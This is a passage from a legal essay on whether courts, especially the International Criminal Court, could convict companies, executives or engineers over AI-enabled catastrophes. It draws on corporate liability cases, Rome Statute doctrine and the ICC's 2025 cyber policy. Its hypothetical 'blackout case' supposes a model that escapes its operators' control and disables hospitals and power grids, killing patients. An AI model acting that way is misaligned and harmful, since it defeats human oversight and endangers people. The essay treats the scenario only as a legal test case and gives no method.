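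Swedish courts can fine companies for crimes committed in their business and confiscate the profits, but they do not convict them. An Associated Press report published by TRT World said prosecutors wanted a fine of 3 million kronor and the confiscation of 1.4 billion. By May 2026 they were asking to confiscate 2.4 billion, according to The Index Post's *The South Sudan Blood Oil Trial in Sweden Nears Its Judgment* (2026). The fine would add almost nothing to either sum.

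The Dutch think tank Clingendael, in *From Sudan to Stockholm* (2025), concluded from the trial that executives may face criminal liability if they fail to respond adequately to human rights violations. That seems too broad, because the prosecutors allege that the two men asked for something they understood would lead to crimes. An executive who only responded badly to reports of abuse would be much harder to convict of complicity.

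### Parents and subsidiaries

Multinational companies are groups of separate legal persons. A parent company may own all the shares in a subsidiary, choose its directors and take its profits without being liable for its crimes. To convict the parent, prosecutors usually need to show that its own people took part or that the subsidiary acted as its agent. They could pursue Lafarge's parent company because its chief executive had approved the dealings in Syria. If the Syrian managers had arranged the payments and hidden them from the Paris head office, the case against the parent would have been far weaker.

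The Bhopal gas leak shows how badly cross-border prosecution can turn out for victims. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, which was just over half owned by the American company Union Carbide. In 2010 an Indian court convicted the subsidiary and seven of its former managers of causing death by negligence. It fined the subsidiary 500,000 rupees, then about $11,000, and sentenced the managers to two years in prison. The American parent never appeared before the court, and its former chairman, Warren Anderson, died in the United States without facing trial.

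Civil courts have become more willing to hear claims against parent companies for harm caused by their subsidiaries. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, because Vedanta might have taken on a duty of care by supervising the mine's environmental standards. A parent that promises to supervise its subsidiaries may therefore be easier to sue than one that leaves them alone, which may discourage supervision. Failure-to-prevent offences avoid some of this problem, since a parent can be liable for failing to prevent a subsidiary's bribery. But prosecutors must show that the subsidiary was performing services for the parent, and ownership alone does not prove that.

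Corporate structure may matter less for an AI developer. A mining group makes decisions in one country about mines in another, whereas the company that trains a model often also decides when to release it. If the release was the careless act, prosecutors would not need to trace it from a foreign subsidiary to its parent, although they might still need to bring a foreign company to court.

### Officers who should have prevented it

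Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can convict a senior officer without proof that the officer knew about the violation. Prosecutors need to show only that the officer had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct it and did not do so.

The doctrine comes from food and drug law. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. There was no evidence that Dotterweich knew about the shipments, and the jury had acquitted the company. The better-known case involved John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and later found rats there again. Park had delegated the problem to subordinates and argued that he could have done nothing more. The Supreme Court upheld his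 conviction in 1975. It accepted that an officer who was powerless to prevent a violation should be acquitted, but Park had reason to know that his subordinates were failing.

The penalties are usually light, and courts justify the rule partly on that basis. Park was fined $250. But officers can also go to prison. After eggs from Quality Egg caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, its owner, Jack DeCoster, and chief operating officer, Peter DeCoster, pleaded guilty as responsible officers, though they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, partly because the two men had been careless about conditions on their farms.

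The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only to certain offences, mainly under laws that protect public health and safety. The federal Clean Water Act and Clean Air Act also mention responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors cannot use the doctrine to convict a chief executive of murder because an employee killed someone. Critics think even a short prison sentence is too harsh for someone who did not knowingly do wrong.

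### Which tools suit carelessness?

The Lafarge and Lundin cases are poor guides to prosecuting an accident, because both depend on showing that executives understood whom they were dealing with. An AI developer that releases a model after hurried testing may not know who will misuse it, or that anyone will.

Failure-to-prevent offences are poorly suited to harms caused by AI models, because they punish a company for crimes by people who work for it or provide services to it. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is a customer at most, and if a model causes deaths without anyone directing it to, there may be no human crime to prevent. Lawmakers would have to write a different offence covering the model's dangerous uses or behaviour, although they could keep the rule that the company must prove it took reasonable precautions.

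An offence of gross organisational negligence, like British corporate manslaughter, fits best when a large developer's mistakes are spread across several teams. It would let a court consider together the testing schedule, the warnings and the pressure to release. It is also fairer than the American method to a developer that took proper care but had one reckless employee. The American method is easier for prosecutors, but in the BP case it worked only because Congress had made ordinary negligence enough for the crime.

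Officer liability could complement either method, because fining a company does not punish the people who set the schedule. Such liability requires a definite rule for the officer to enforce, such as a duty to complete certain tests before release. The EU's environmental offences have the same limitation, since even serious negligence is criminal only if the conduct was already unlawful. Factories and warehouses have had definite rules for generations, but the rules for advanced AI are recent and mostly carry civil penalties.

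In 1838, when steamboat boilers were exploding on American rivers, Congress wrote special rules for this dangerous new technology. It made neglect by captains, engineers and pilots enough for a manslaughter conviction, and the offence to which BP's subsidiary pleaded guilty dates from that law. A later amendment covered executives of companies that own ships, but only if they knowingly and willfully allowed the neglect. An executive who carelessly hired too few engineers could therefore not be convicted.

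## Would a catastrophe caused by AI be a crime under the Rome Statute?

Most catastrophes caused by AI would not be crimes under the Rome Statute, because the Statute does not punish mass death as such. Under a national manslaughter law, prosecutors can bring a case over deaths caused by a company's carelessness. At the Court, they must also show that the deaths were part of a war, an organised attack on civilians, an attempt to destroy a group or one state's use of force against another. Accidents and most misuse of AI would not meet this requirement.

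Three hypothetical cases illustrate the limits. All three occur in the Court's member countries and meet the definition of catastrophic harm.

- In the targeting case, an army at war uses a developer's model to sort phone records and drone footage and propose people to bomb. Officers discover that most of the people on the list are civilians but order the strikes anyway, killing 2,000.
- In the pathogen case, a private group of about 40 people wants to kill as many people as possible. It uses a released model to make a pathogen and spreads it in a city in peacetime. The outbreak kills 100,000.
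- In the blackout case, a model escapes its operators' control and disables hospitals and power grids. Nobody told it to do so, and several hundred patients die.

*Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a paper by Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, points out that the Statute's limit to natural persons excludes AI applications as well as corporations. People can still commit crimes by using AI as a tool, and the law treats a killing by computer like a killing by gun. Prosecutors therefore have to find human conduct that fits one of the Statute's four crimes.

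### War crimes

A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. Under the test used by the Court's judges, as given in the Prosecutor's Office's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), the conflict must have played a substantial part in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit the crime, in its purpose, or in the way the perpetrator carried it out. Someone who murders a business rival during a war for unrelated reasons has committed murder, but not a war crime.

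The targeting case easily passes this test, and directing attacks at people known to be civilians is a war crime under Article 8. The officers could not excuse themselves by showing that the software worked as its makers intended. The Office noted in the draft that the authorised use of a system for its planned purpose can still be criminal, and gave the example of software that assigns and approves targets automatically. Officers who never checked the list might also be guilty if they knew that the model could barely distinguish fighters from civilians. The Court's judges have accepted that an indiscriminate attack can count as an intentional attack on civilians, especially if the damage is so great that the attackers appear to have meant to harm them.

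But if the officers had honestly believed the list, the same deaths would probably not be a war crime. Chatham House's researchers describe an operator who has little time to approve a list of enemy computer networks and no way to check how an AI system compiled it. If the system then attacks a civilian network, they think the operator is unlikely to be liable, because he or she neither intended nor foresaw the result.

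The pathogen and blackout cases happen in peacetime, so they cannot involve war crimes. In 2017 the Court's member states added the use of biological weapons to the list of war crimes, but this provision also requires an armed conflict, and it binds only the members that accept it. The Office thinks an armed conflict could in principle begin and continue entirely by cyber means. But both sides would have to be states or organised armed groups, and the escaped model in the blackout case is neither.

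Even if that model had escaped from a military network during a war, its actions might not count as an "attack" under the rules on war crimes. Chatham House's researchers question whether the term covers something an AI system starts by itself, because nobody carried it out deliberately.

### Genocide and aggression

Genocide does not require a war, but the accused must have intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The Court's Elements of Crimes also require the killing or other prohibited act to be part of a clear pattern of similar conduct against the group or to be capable by itself of destroying the group.

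The officers in the targeting case would be guilty of genocide only if they meant to destroy such a group. Killing civilians because they live near enemy positions is a different crime. The pathogen case could be genocide if the attackers chose the city to wipe out an ethnic minority there. A sufficiently deadly pathogen might be able to destroy the minority by itself, in which case prosecutors would not need to show a wider pattern of attacks. Attackers who want to kill everyone have probably not committed genocide, because they have not singled out a protected group. The blackout case would not be genocide, because no human intended to destroy anyone.

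Aggression is the narrowest of the four crimes. Only a person in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, and the state's use of force must be a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter. In the targeting case, the leaders who started the war might be guilty if they had no lawful reason to start it, but the strikes on civilians would not by themselves turn a war of self-defence into aggression. A private group's use of a pathogen could be part of an act of aggression only if a state had sent the group or was substantially involved. The blackout case involves no use of force by a state. When the Chatham House paper was published in January 2026, the Court had not prosecuted anyone for aggression.

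### What counts as an organisation?

Crimes against humanity are the category most likely to cover a peacetime catastrophe. Under Article 7, prosecutors must prove an act such as murder or extermination, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack must involve multiple such acts and follow or further a "State or organizational policy to commit such attack". The accused must also have known of the attack.

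The pathogen case fits much of this definition. An attack does not have to be military, and the residents of the city are civilians. The defence would probably fail if it argued that spreading a pathogen once is a single act. When they authorised the investigation of Kenya's election violence, judges of the ICC (2010) accepted that an attack can be widespread through "the singular effect of an inhumane act of extraordinary magnitude", a phrase they took from the Yugoslavia tribunal. The outbreak also killed 100,000 people, so it is hard to say that the attackers killed only once.

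It is less clear that the group is an organisation, a term the judges disagreed about in the Kenya decision. Violence after the December 2007 election killed more than a thousand people, in what the Prosecutor called hundreds of incidents "with varying degrees of organization". Supporters of one party attacked supporters of the other, who retaliated, and the police also killed many people. Some of those behind the attacks were not acting for the state, so the judges had to decide whether a loosely organised private network could have the kind of policy that Article 7 requires.

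Two of the three judges held that it could. They thought the important question was whether a group has the capability to carry out acts that "infringe on basic human values", and that its formal nature should not decide the matter. They listed six considerations, none of them essential:

- a responsible command or an established hierarchy;
- the means to carry out a widespread or systematic attack on civilians;
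- control over part of a state's territory;
- criminal activity against civilians as a primary purpose;
- an explicit or implicit intention to attack civilians;
- membership of a larger group that meets some or all of these criteria.

Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented. According to the ICC (2010) press release on the decision, he believed that the law on crimes against humanity exists to protect the international community from the extremely grave threat that such policies pose. He therefore thought the policy had to come from a state or from the policy-making level of a "State-like organization", which would generally exclude criminal gangs and mobs, however brutal they were. Kaul dissented again when the same judges summoned three Kenyan suspects, including the future president Uhuru Kenyatta (Kaul 2011, *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hans-Peter Kaul*).

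Hansen (2011) traced the dispute to a disagreement about which crimes threaten humanity and what the Court is for. The Court should leave gangs to national police if it exists to deal with governments and rebel armies that attack civilians, but the type of group behind an attack matters much less if the Court exists to deal with mass atrocities.

Later judges have mostly followed the majority. In the 2021 judgment against Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, the judges asked whether the group had "sufficient resources, means and capacity" to carry out the attack. The Office used the same test in its draft cyber policy and said hacker groups and corporations could qualify in appropriate cases.

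The 40 attackers in the pathogen case would probably pass the majority's test if they had a leader. They controlled no territory and belonged to no larger group, but they had the means to attack, and killing civilians was their whole purpose. They would probably fail Kaul's test. A larger group might pass both tests. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had thousands of followers, its own laboratories and departments that it called ministries. It had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons.

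AI weakens the case for Kaul's test, which requires a state-like body. That requirement made sense when hardly anyone else could kill on a catastrophic scale, but a capable model could give a few dozen people abilities that used to need a government programme. Kaul was right to worry about bringing every violent gang before the International Criminal Court, but a group that can kill 100,000 people poses the kind of threat he thought the law was meant to address.

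A lone attacker with the same pathogen would still fall outside Article 7, because one person is not an organisation and the policy requirement exists partly to exclude people acting alone. The attacker could face charges of murder and terrorism in a national court, but terrorism is not one of the Court's crimes, and Article 7 requires an organisation however many victims there are. If the attacker had two or three helpers, prosecutors could argue that the model gave them the capacity of a much larger group, but the group would have little hierarchy. The Court can therefore prosecute less of the harm caused with a model as the model lets people do more alone.

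### A policy of releasing a product

Someone might argue that the developer's own policy led to the killing of 100,000 civilians in the pathogen case. The developer has the staff, money and hierarchy of an organisation, and its decision to release the model, perhaps after months of debate and a board vote, was a policy in the ordinary sense.

The argument fails because Article 7 requires a policy of attacking civilians. Under the Elements of Crimes, the organisation must "actively promote or encourage" the attack. A board that releases a model to win customers is promoting a product, not an attack. The judges in the Kenya decision also held that civilians must be the primary object of the attack and not incidental victims. A carmaker that sells cars with defective brakes may kill people through greed or carelessness, but it has not attacked them.

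A commercial motive is no defence for an AI developer, just as it is no defence for the Cambodian evictions. But a land grab requires driving people off the land, whereas the developer's plan would succeed just as well without any deaths.

Prosecutors might do better to focus on what the developer failed to do. Suppose its safety staff had warned the board that the model could help people make pathogens, and the board released it without safeguards because a rival was about to launch. According to a footnote in the Elements, an organisation can in exceptional circumstances carry out a policy by deliberately failing to act, but only if the failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". Judges cannot infer the policy solely from inaction.

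The footnote would cover a government that keeps its police in their barracks so that a mob can attack a minority, but not a board that ignored a warning to save time, however reckless that was. Even if the board left the model available after a first attack, prosecutors would have to prove that it wanted to encourage another, not just keep its subscribers.

A developer could still have a criminal policy of its own. If its managers adapted a model to help a militia find and kill members of an ethnic minority, the attack would be part of the model's purpose. The policy also doesn't have to be the accused's own. In the pathogen case, the attackers' policy could make the killings a crime against humanity, and an employee of the developer who helped the attackers might be an accomplice, depending on what the employee knew and wanted.

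### The three cases and the four crimes

The table shows whether each case could meet the definitions, before anyone asks which individuals are guilty.

| Case | War crimes | Genocide | Aggression | Crimes against humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting: an army knowingly bombs civilians on a model's list | Yes | Only with intent to destroy a protected group | Only if the state's leaders waged the war in manifest violation of the UN Charter | Only if the strikes were part of a policy to attack civilians |
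| Pathogen: a private group kills 100,000 people in peacetime | No | Only with intent to destroy a protected group | Only if a state sent the group or was substantially involved | Probably, but not under Kaul's test |
| Blackout: a model disables hospitals and power grids on nobody's instruction | No | No | No | No |

However many people die in the blackout case, it is not a crime against humanity, because nobody has attacked the hospitals or their patients in the sense of Article 7. If a government had ordered hackers to cause the same blackout as part of a campaign against civilians, the deaths could be murder as a crime against humanity. The Office wrote in its draft that this crime can include hacking power grids, water supplies or hospitals, and that even a cyber operation with few deaths can qualify if it belongs to a wider attack.

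A blackout that caused billions of dollars in damage but no deaths or injuries would fit the Court's crimes even less well. Crimes against humanity are offences against people and do not include economic loss alone. In wartime, destroying an enemy's property without military necessity can be a war crime, and the Office thinks that property can include data. But it took no position in the draft on whether disabling computers, without any risk of death, injury or physical damage, is an "attack" under the other war crimes provisions.

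The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers much more than the Rome Statute does. The Statute might cover a model's expert help with a weapon if an organised group or an army used the weapon. It doesn't cover the law's other two causes, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, unless someone was using the model to attack people. The developer would be most directly to blame for catastrophes with these two causes, because there may be no terrorist or general to share the responsibility.

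### The 2025 cyber policy

The Office published the final version of its *Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* on 3 December 2025, a day before its environmental policy. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy creates no new crimes and does not expand the Court's jurisdiction. Ordinary hacking and online fraud remain matters for national courts unless they are part of a crime under the Statute or help someone commit one. CADE found no publicly known case at the Court that focused on cyber-enabled crimes.

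The draft's section on criminal responsibility has one paragraph on AI, in which the Office described a spectrum. At one end, people use AI simply as a tool, as the officers do in the targeting case. At the other end is a possible future system that surpasses human cognition and might be a person. In between are autonomous tools that have effects their designers and users did not intend or even foresee. The blackout case belongs in the middle, and the Office said only that it would apply the same principles as in any other case, including the requirement of a guilty state of mind. According to ASIL, the final policy recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and that the Office needs to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility.

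The final policy covers companies in more detail. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025) quotes two paragraphs on crimes committed in a commercial context. The Office says it will investigate crimes by individuals equally, whether or not the crimes are connected with business. If it has reason to believe a company or its staff are involved in a cyber-enabled crime, it may contact them directly to notify them of their alleged involvement, prompt the company to investigate itself, or warn it of the legal and financial risks. After such a warning, an executive would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

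This could matter to a developer that supplies an army. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* warns that armed forces increasingly depend on private companies for cloud storage and AI tools, and that these suppliers should consider the risk of complicity when they vet customers. The paragraphs change very little for a developer that sells a chatbot to the public, because the Office still needs one of the Court's crimes to investigate.

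The cyber policy also lacks the promise of particular consideration that made the 2016 policy paper attractive as a model. The Office instead promises to treat cyber-enabled crimes "on an equal basis with other types of criminality", a passage quoted in GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*. The draft adds that using cyber means will not by itself make a crime more or less serious, although the Office will consider knock-on effects on critical services. The Office's own policy on new technology therefore does not give AI the kind of priority that supporters of the analogy have in mind.

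Critics wanted the draft to cover AI in more detail. In its *Comments on the International Criminal Court Office of the Prosecutor* (2025), Human Rights Watch asked the Office to address military systems that help commanders choose targets. It argued that armies use such tools despite general awareness that they can have unintended effects. It also complained that the draft avoided the role of technology companies, a gap that the paragraphs on commercial activity partly fill. But Human Rights Watch did not want to criminalise the sale of a product that someone later misuses. It would consider criminal liability only if a provider's actions directly facilitated an international crime and prosecutors could link those actions to a person at the company with the necessary knowledge, intent and responsibility.

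The AI working group of the ICC Bar Association (ICCBA), which represents defence and victims' lawyers at the Court, wanted the Office to treat AI separately from other cyber tools. In the ICCBA's *Position Paper*, the group asked how the rules on responsibility apply when a system is opaque or partly autonomous. It also asked the Office to confirm that acts such as autonomous targeting could be international crimes in themselves, not only as part of a larger criminal campaign. That confirmation would help in the targeting case, where prosecutors might otherwise treat the software as a minor detail of a conventional war.

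*Introduction to the Symposium* (Urs, 2025) summarises two opposing criticisms. Christine Carpenter thought the Office's catch-all approach did not deal with AI that leaves no human responsible. Kenneth Chan Yoon Onn warned that a Court too eager to fit new technology into old definitions could extend its crimes by analogy, which Article 22 of the Statute forbids. Carpenter is right that there is a gap, and the blackout case falls into it, but a policy paper cannot close it for the reason Chan gives. If prosecutors called the escaped model's blackout an attack on civilians, they would be inventing a crime, and only the member states can add one to the Statute.

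## Could an executive or engineer of an AI developer be convicted?

The Court could convict an executive or engineer who knew that a customer was planning an international crime and helped anyway. It could convict almost no one for carelessly releasing a dangerous model, even if the release led to 100,000 deaths.

The developer's staff can share liability for a crime only if someone has committed one. In the targeting case, an army commits a crime by knowingly bombing civilians whom a model listed as targets. The pathogen case, where a private group uses a model to start an epidemic, probably also involves a crime. The blackout case, where a model disables hospitals without anyone's instruction, does not. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) makes the same distinction between crimes that people commit with AI and harm that an AI system does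 by itself.

### The ladder of mental states

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires prosecutors to prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who blows up an airliner to claim the insurance on its cargo intends the passengers' deaths in this sense, even while regretting them.

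The Court's judges take the word "will" seriously. In the Ntaganda judgment and several earlier decisions, they read it as near certainty, which excludes most of the states of mind that lead to industrial disasters. Criminal lawyers arrange these states in a ladder:

| Mental state | What the accused thought | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted the result | Yes |
| Near certainty | Did not want the result, but was practically sure it would happen | Yes |
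| Recklessness | Saw a serious and unjustified risk, and took it | No |
| Negligence | Missed a risk that a careful person would have noticed | No |
| Strict liability | Irrelevant, because causing the harm is enough | No |

The Yugoslavia tribunal required less than Article 30 does, and convicted people of attacking civilians on the basis of recklessness. Coco illustrates the difference with a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. The general could be guilty of a war crime under the tribunal's approach, but has a good defence under Article 30 unless the weapon was so unreliable that such a strike was practically certain to happen.

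### One per cent, twenty per cent, ninety-five per cent

Suppose three developers are each about to release a model. Each developer's board has a written estimate, which it believes, of the chance that a group will use the model to kill about 100,000 people. The estimates, invented for illustration, are 1%, 20% and 95%.

Only the third board, which saw a 95% chance of harm, comes near the Article 30 standard. That standard requires near certainty, but the judges have never put a number on it. A prosecutor would argue that nobody is ever much more than 95% sure about the future, and the defence would reply that the board still saw a 5% chance that no harm would occur. The court could accept either argument.

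The board that estimated a 20% chance of 100,000 deaths is reckless by any ordinary standard, since that risk is equivalent, on average, to 20,000 deaths. But the test under Article 30 is how sure people were that the harm would occur, regardless of its size. The board therefore does not meet the standard, although a soldier who is certain of killing one civilian would.

Whether a board that accepts a 1% risk is reckless depends on how good its reasons are. No regulator would knowingly accept a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths from a chemical plant. But the Court would not need to decide whether the board was reckless, because recklessness is not enough for a conviction there.

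Prosecutors might try to raise the lower estimates by measuring the risk over a longer period. If the chance of an attack is 20% a year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 89%. They might also argue that a developer with hundreds of millions of users can be practically sure that some of them will commit crimes with its model. But the same argument would apply to a carmaker, which can be equally sure that some of its customers will drive drunk and kill people, and nobody thinks it intends those deaths. Judges would probably want the accused to have foreseen something much more specific.

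### Committing the crime

Besides proving the required mental state, prosecutors must link the accused to the crime through a mode of liability. Under Article 25(3)(a), a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others, or through another person.

An engineer might commit a war crime alone by sabotaging a model. In Coco's example, a state's cyber specialist secretly alters the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it identifies hospitals and shelters as military targets. The enemy's army trusts the system and bombs them. The specialist has used the system as a tool to commit the crime, and a developer's employee who planted the same flaw for the same reason would be just as guilty. In *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, Winter (2021) thinks this will rarely happen, because programmers have no motive to do it and their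 colleagues would probably notice.

To be convicted, an engineer must have caused the result. The chapter *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) proposes asking whether the programmer could foresee the risk and whether dealing with it was part of their job. On this test, an engineer would not be responsible for an unforeseeable mistake by an outside firm that labelled the training images, but might be responsible for sabotage by hackers that the engineer should have foreseen and protected against. By the same reasoning, a developer that had tested whether its model could help someone misuse pathogens could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable. This would establish causation, but the developer's staff could be convicted only if they also had the mental state that Article 30 requires.

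Joint commission requires a common plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, and each participant must make a contribution without which the plan would fail. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a targeting system's errors, a software engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who then orders the strike. All three are guilty if they were working together and knew what would follow. An ordinary sale of software to an army is not such a plan. The board and the terrorists in the pathogen case also have no common plan, because the board wants subscribers and does not share the group's aim of killing people.

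A person can also commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty. An engineer who rigged a targeting system so that unsuspecting soldiers killed civilians would fit this description. Some scholars would also treat the AI system itself as the innocent intermediary. Coco objects that the system is simply an instrument, not a person being used as one. The human who uses the system to kill is a perpetrator on either view.

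Article 25(3)(b) covers people who order, solicit or induce a crime. Coco's example is an engineer at an intelligence agency who codes a social media algorithm to promote posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority, knowing that attacks will follow. Prosecutors would have to show that the posts influenced the attackers, because nobody can induce a person who has already made up their mind. They would have a harder case against the staff of a company whose algorithm promoted the same posts only because angry people stay online longer. They would have to prove that the staff knew how the posts were affecting the people who went on to attack.

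### Helping a customer

Most developers who contribute to a crime will do so by supplying something useful to the people who commit it. Two provisions cover this kind of help, and the difference between them could decide a case.

Suppose the group in the pathogen case pays for its access to the model. The developer's monitoring staff find conversations in which members discuss which city to infect, and report the conversations to a manager. The manager understands the report but leaves the account open because the group is a large customer and the company has had a poor quarter.

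Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" a crime, including by providing the means to commit it. But the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a manager whose purpose was to keep revenue may not meet that requirement. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that helpers knew they were assisting a crime, and France's highest court took a similar view in the Lafarge case. The manager might therefore be guilty under either of those approaches but not under Article 25(3)(c). Even under that article, a helper need not share the attackers' special aim, so someone who deliberately assists a genocide can be guilty without wishing to destroy the group.

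Winter rejects aiding as a basis for convicting developers on another ground, that few programmers direct their work at a specific crime. In a 1999 judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb politician, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" at a particular crime. Winter's argument has been weaker since 2014, when the tribunal's appeal judges held that specific direction is not a requirement. But the ICC's purpose requirement leads to much the same result.

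Article 25(3)(d) fits the manager's case better. It applies to someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. The manager knew of that intention, so the motive for leaving the account open does not matter. Coco thinks the provision could apply to a technology supplier that keeps maintaining an AI system for a client it knows is using the system to commit crimes.

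However, the provision does not cover help to a lone attacker, because it applies only to crimes committed by a group. It also requires knowledge of the group's intention at the time of the contribution, so a manager who closed the account as soon as they read the report would not be guilty for the months before. An executive who knew only that terrorists might misuse the model would not meet this requirement either, because they did not know what this particular group intended.

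Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would extend the provision to that executive's kind of knowledge, at least for military systems. They rely on the Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Prosecutors charged Katanga as a principal perpetrator of an attack on the village of Bogoro, but the judges convicted him as an accessory because he had supplied weapons and helped organise the attack. Scharf and Bazzy compare him to people who build or deploy an AI targeting system knowing that it carries a substantial risk of unlawful killing.

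The parallel fails on the most important point, which is knowledge. The judges convicted Katanga because he knew that the fighters he was arming intended to attack the people of Bogoro, not because he took the risk that they might. Scharf and Bazzy also cite a scholarly argument that Article 30 allows a lower form of intent, close to recklessness. Pre-trial judges accepted that reading in the Lubanga case in 2007, but other judges rejected it in 2009 in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, and later judgments have required near certainty.

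### Executives as commanders

Under Article 28, superiors who fail to prevent or report their subordinates' crimes can be guilty of those crimes, even if they took no part in them. Military commanders can be guilty even if they did not know about the crimes but "should have known", a standard close to negligence.

Article 28 makes civilian superiors harder to convict than military commanders. A chief executive must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that subordinates were committing them or were about to. The crimes must also concern activities within the executive's effective responsibility and control. If an engineer secretly adapted a model to help a militia find members of an ethnic minority, and the chief executive read a detailed complaint about it and did nothing, the chief executive could be guilty along with the engineer.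 But Article 28 would not make the chief executive liable for the terrorists' crimes in the pathogen case, because a customer is not a subordinate.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators would count as the system's commanders, each with duties adapted from those of military officers. The duty to train subordinates would mean designing and testing the system properly, and the duty to supervise them would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. The duty to discipline would be the only one still directed at people.

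Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. According to reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants and was wrong about 10% of the time, and reviewers often spent only 20 seconds on each target. The army disputes this account and says its analysts identify targets themselves. If the reports are accurate, the people who set the system's threshold for suspicion had more influence over who died than many of the officers who approved the strikes, and Scharf and Bazzy are right that the law should address their role.

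Treating the AI system as a subordinate is a poor way to hold executives or engineers liable, though. Superior responsibility requires a crime by the subordinate, and software without a mind cannot commit one. Even Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no agency or intent. Their proposal also borrows the "should have known" standard, which the Statute applies only to military commanders and people effectively acting as such. A civilian developer may have no control over a system once an army is running it. Scharf and Bazzy prefer to leave the change to judges because states are unlikely to agree on a new treaty, but that is also a reason to doubt that states would accept it from judges.

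The error rate may be more useful to prosecutors. If a system is wrong about one target in ten, and the errors are independent, the chance of 100 strikes without a mistake is less than one in 30,000. An engineer who knows the error rate and the number of planned strikes is practically certain that civilians will die. The defence would answer that armies may lawfully act on imperfect intelligence, and that mistaking a target is different from attacking civilians. This defence weakens as the error rate rises and the human checks become a formality. The prosecution's argument does not require treating the AI system as a subordinate, but the court would have to apply the near-certainty test to the whole campaign.

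### Crimes that were not part of the plan

Another way to convict people for risks they took is joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal developed in the Tadić case. In its extended form, someone who joins a criminal plan is also guilty of further crimes by other members if those crimes were a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan and the person knew they were possible. A politician who helps organise the expulsion of a minority at gunpoint can be guilty of the murders that follow, even if nobody planned them.

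Winter applies this doctrine to the developers of autonomous weapons and breaks it down into five tests:

- The developer and the people using the weapon shared a criminal purpose.
- One of them committed a crime outside that purpose.
- The crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the purpose.
- The developer was aware that it might happen.
- The developer made a significant contribution to the purpose, even if writing the code was lawful in itself.

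The results depend on where the developer works and what they built. Winter would presume that military programmers could foresee the crimes, because they usually know what their army is planning. Winter would presume that general commercial programmers could not, and would make neither presumption about defence contractors. Someone who worked on target recognition would also know its weaknesses better than someone who wrote the navigation software.

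Under this doctrine, a court could convict a contractor who worked inside a defence ministry and knew both that the army meant to expel civilians unlawfully and that the targeting software could not tell them from fighters. But Winter concedes that the ICC does not endorse the extended doctrine. The doctrine does not appear in the Statute, and the Khmer Rouge tribunal in Cambodia refused to apply it. A presumption against military programmers would also conflict with Article 67 of the Statute, which forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused.

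Even if the Court changed its position, the doctrine would rarely apply to the developer of a model on general release. The shared purpose must be criminal from the start, and selling access to a chatbot is not a criminal purpose. Winter suggests that the further crime could be an accidental violation of the laws of war. Coco is more convincing on this point, because if no human had a guilty mind when the weapon killed, there is no further crime for which the developer could share responsibility.

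### Liability without fault

Christine Carpenter, who criticised the draft cyber policy over AI that leaves no human responsible, has proposed strict liability. According to Coco, it would apply to "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. Judges would consider how great the risk was, whether reasonable care could have removed it, and how unusual the activity was.

These criteria resemble the ones that civil courts use for blasting with explosives. They make sense there because a business that profits from a danger that care cannot remove should pay for the damage. They make much less sense as grounds for imprisonment, because the rule would apply most readily to staff who could have done the least to prevent the harm. In the Bemba case in 2009, pre-trial judges wrote that the Statute "does not endorse the concept of strict liability". Scharf and Bazzy want wider liability than the Court now allows,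 but they also reject strict liability because it would remove moral fault from the gravest crimes and require an amendment to the Statute.

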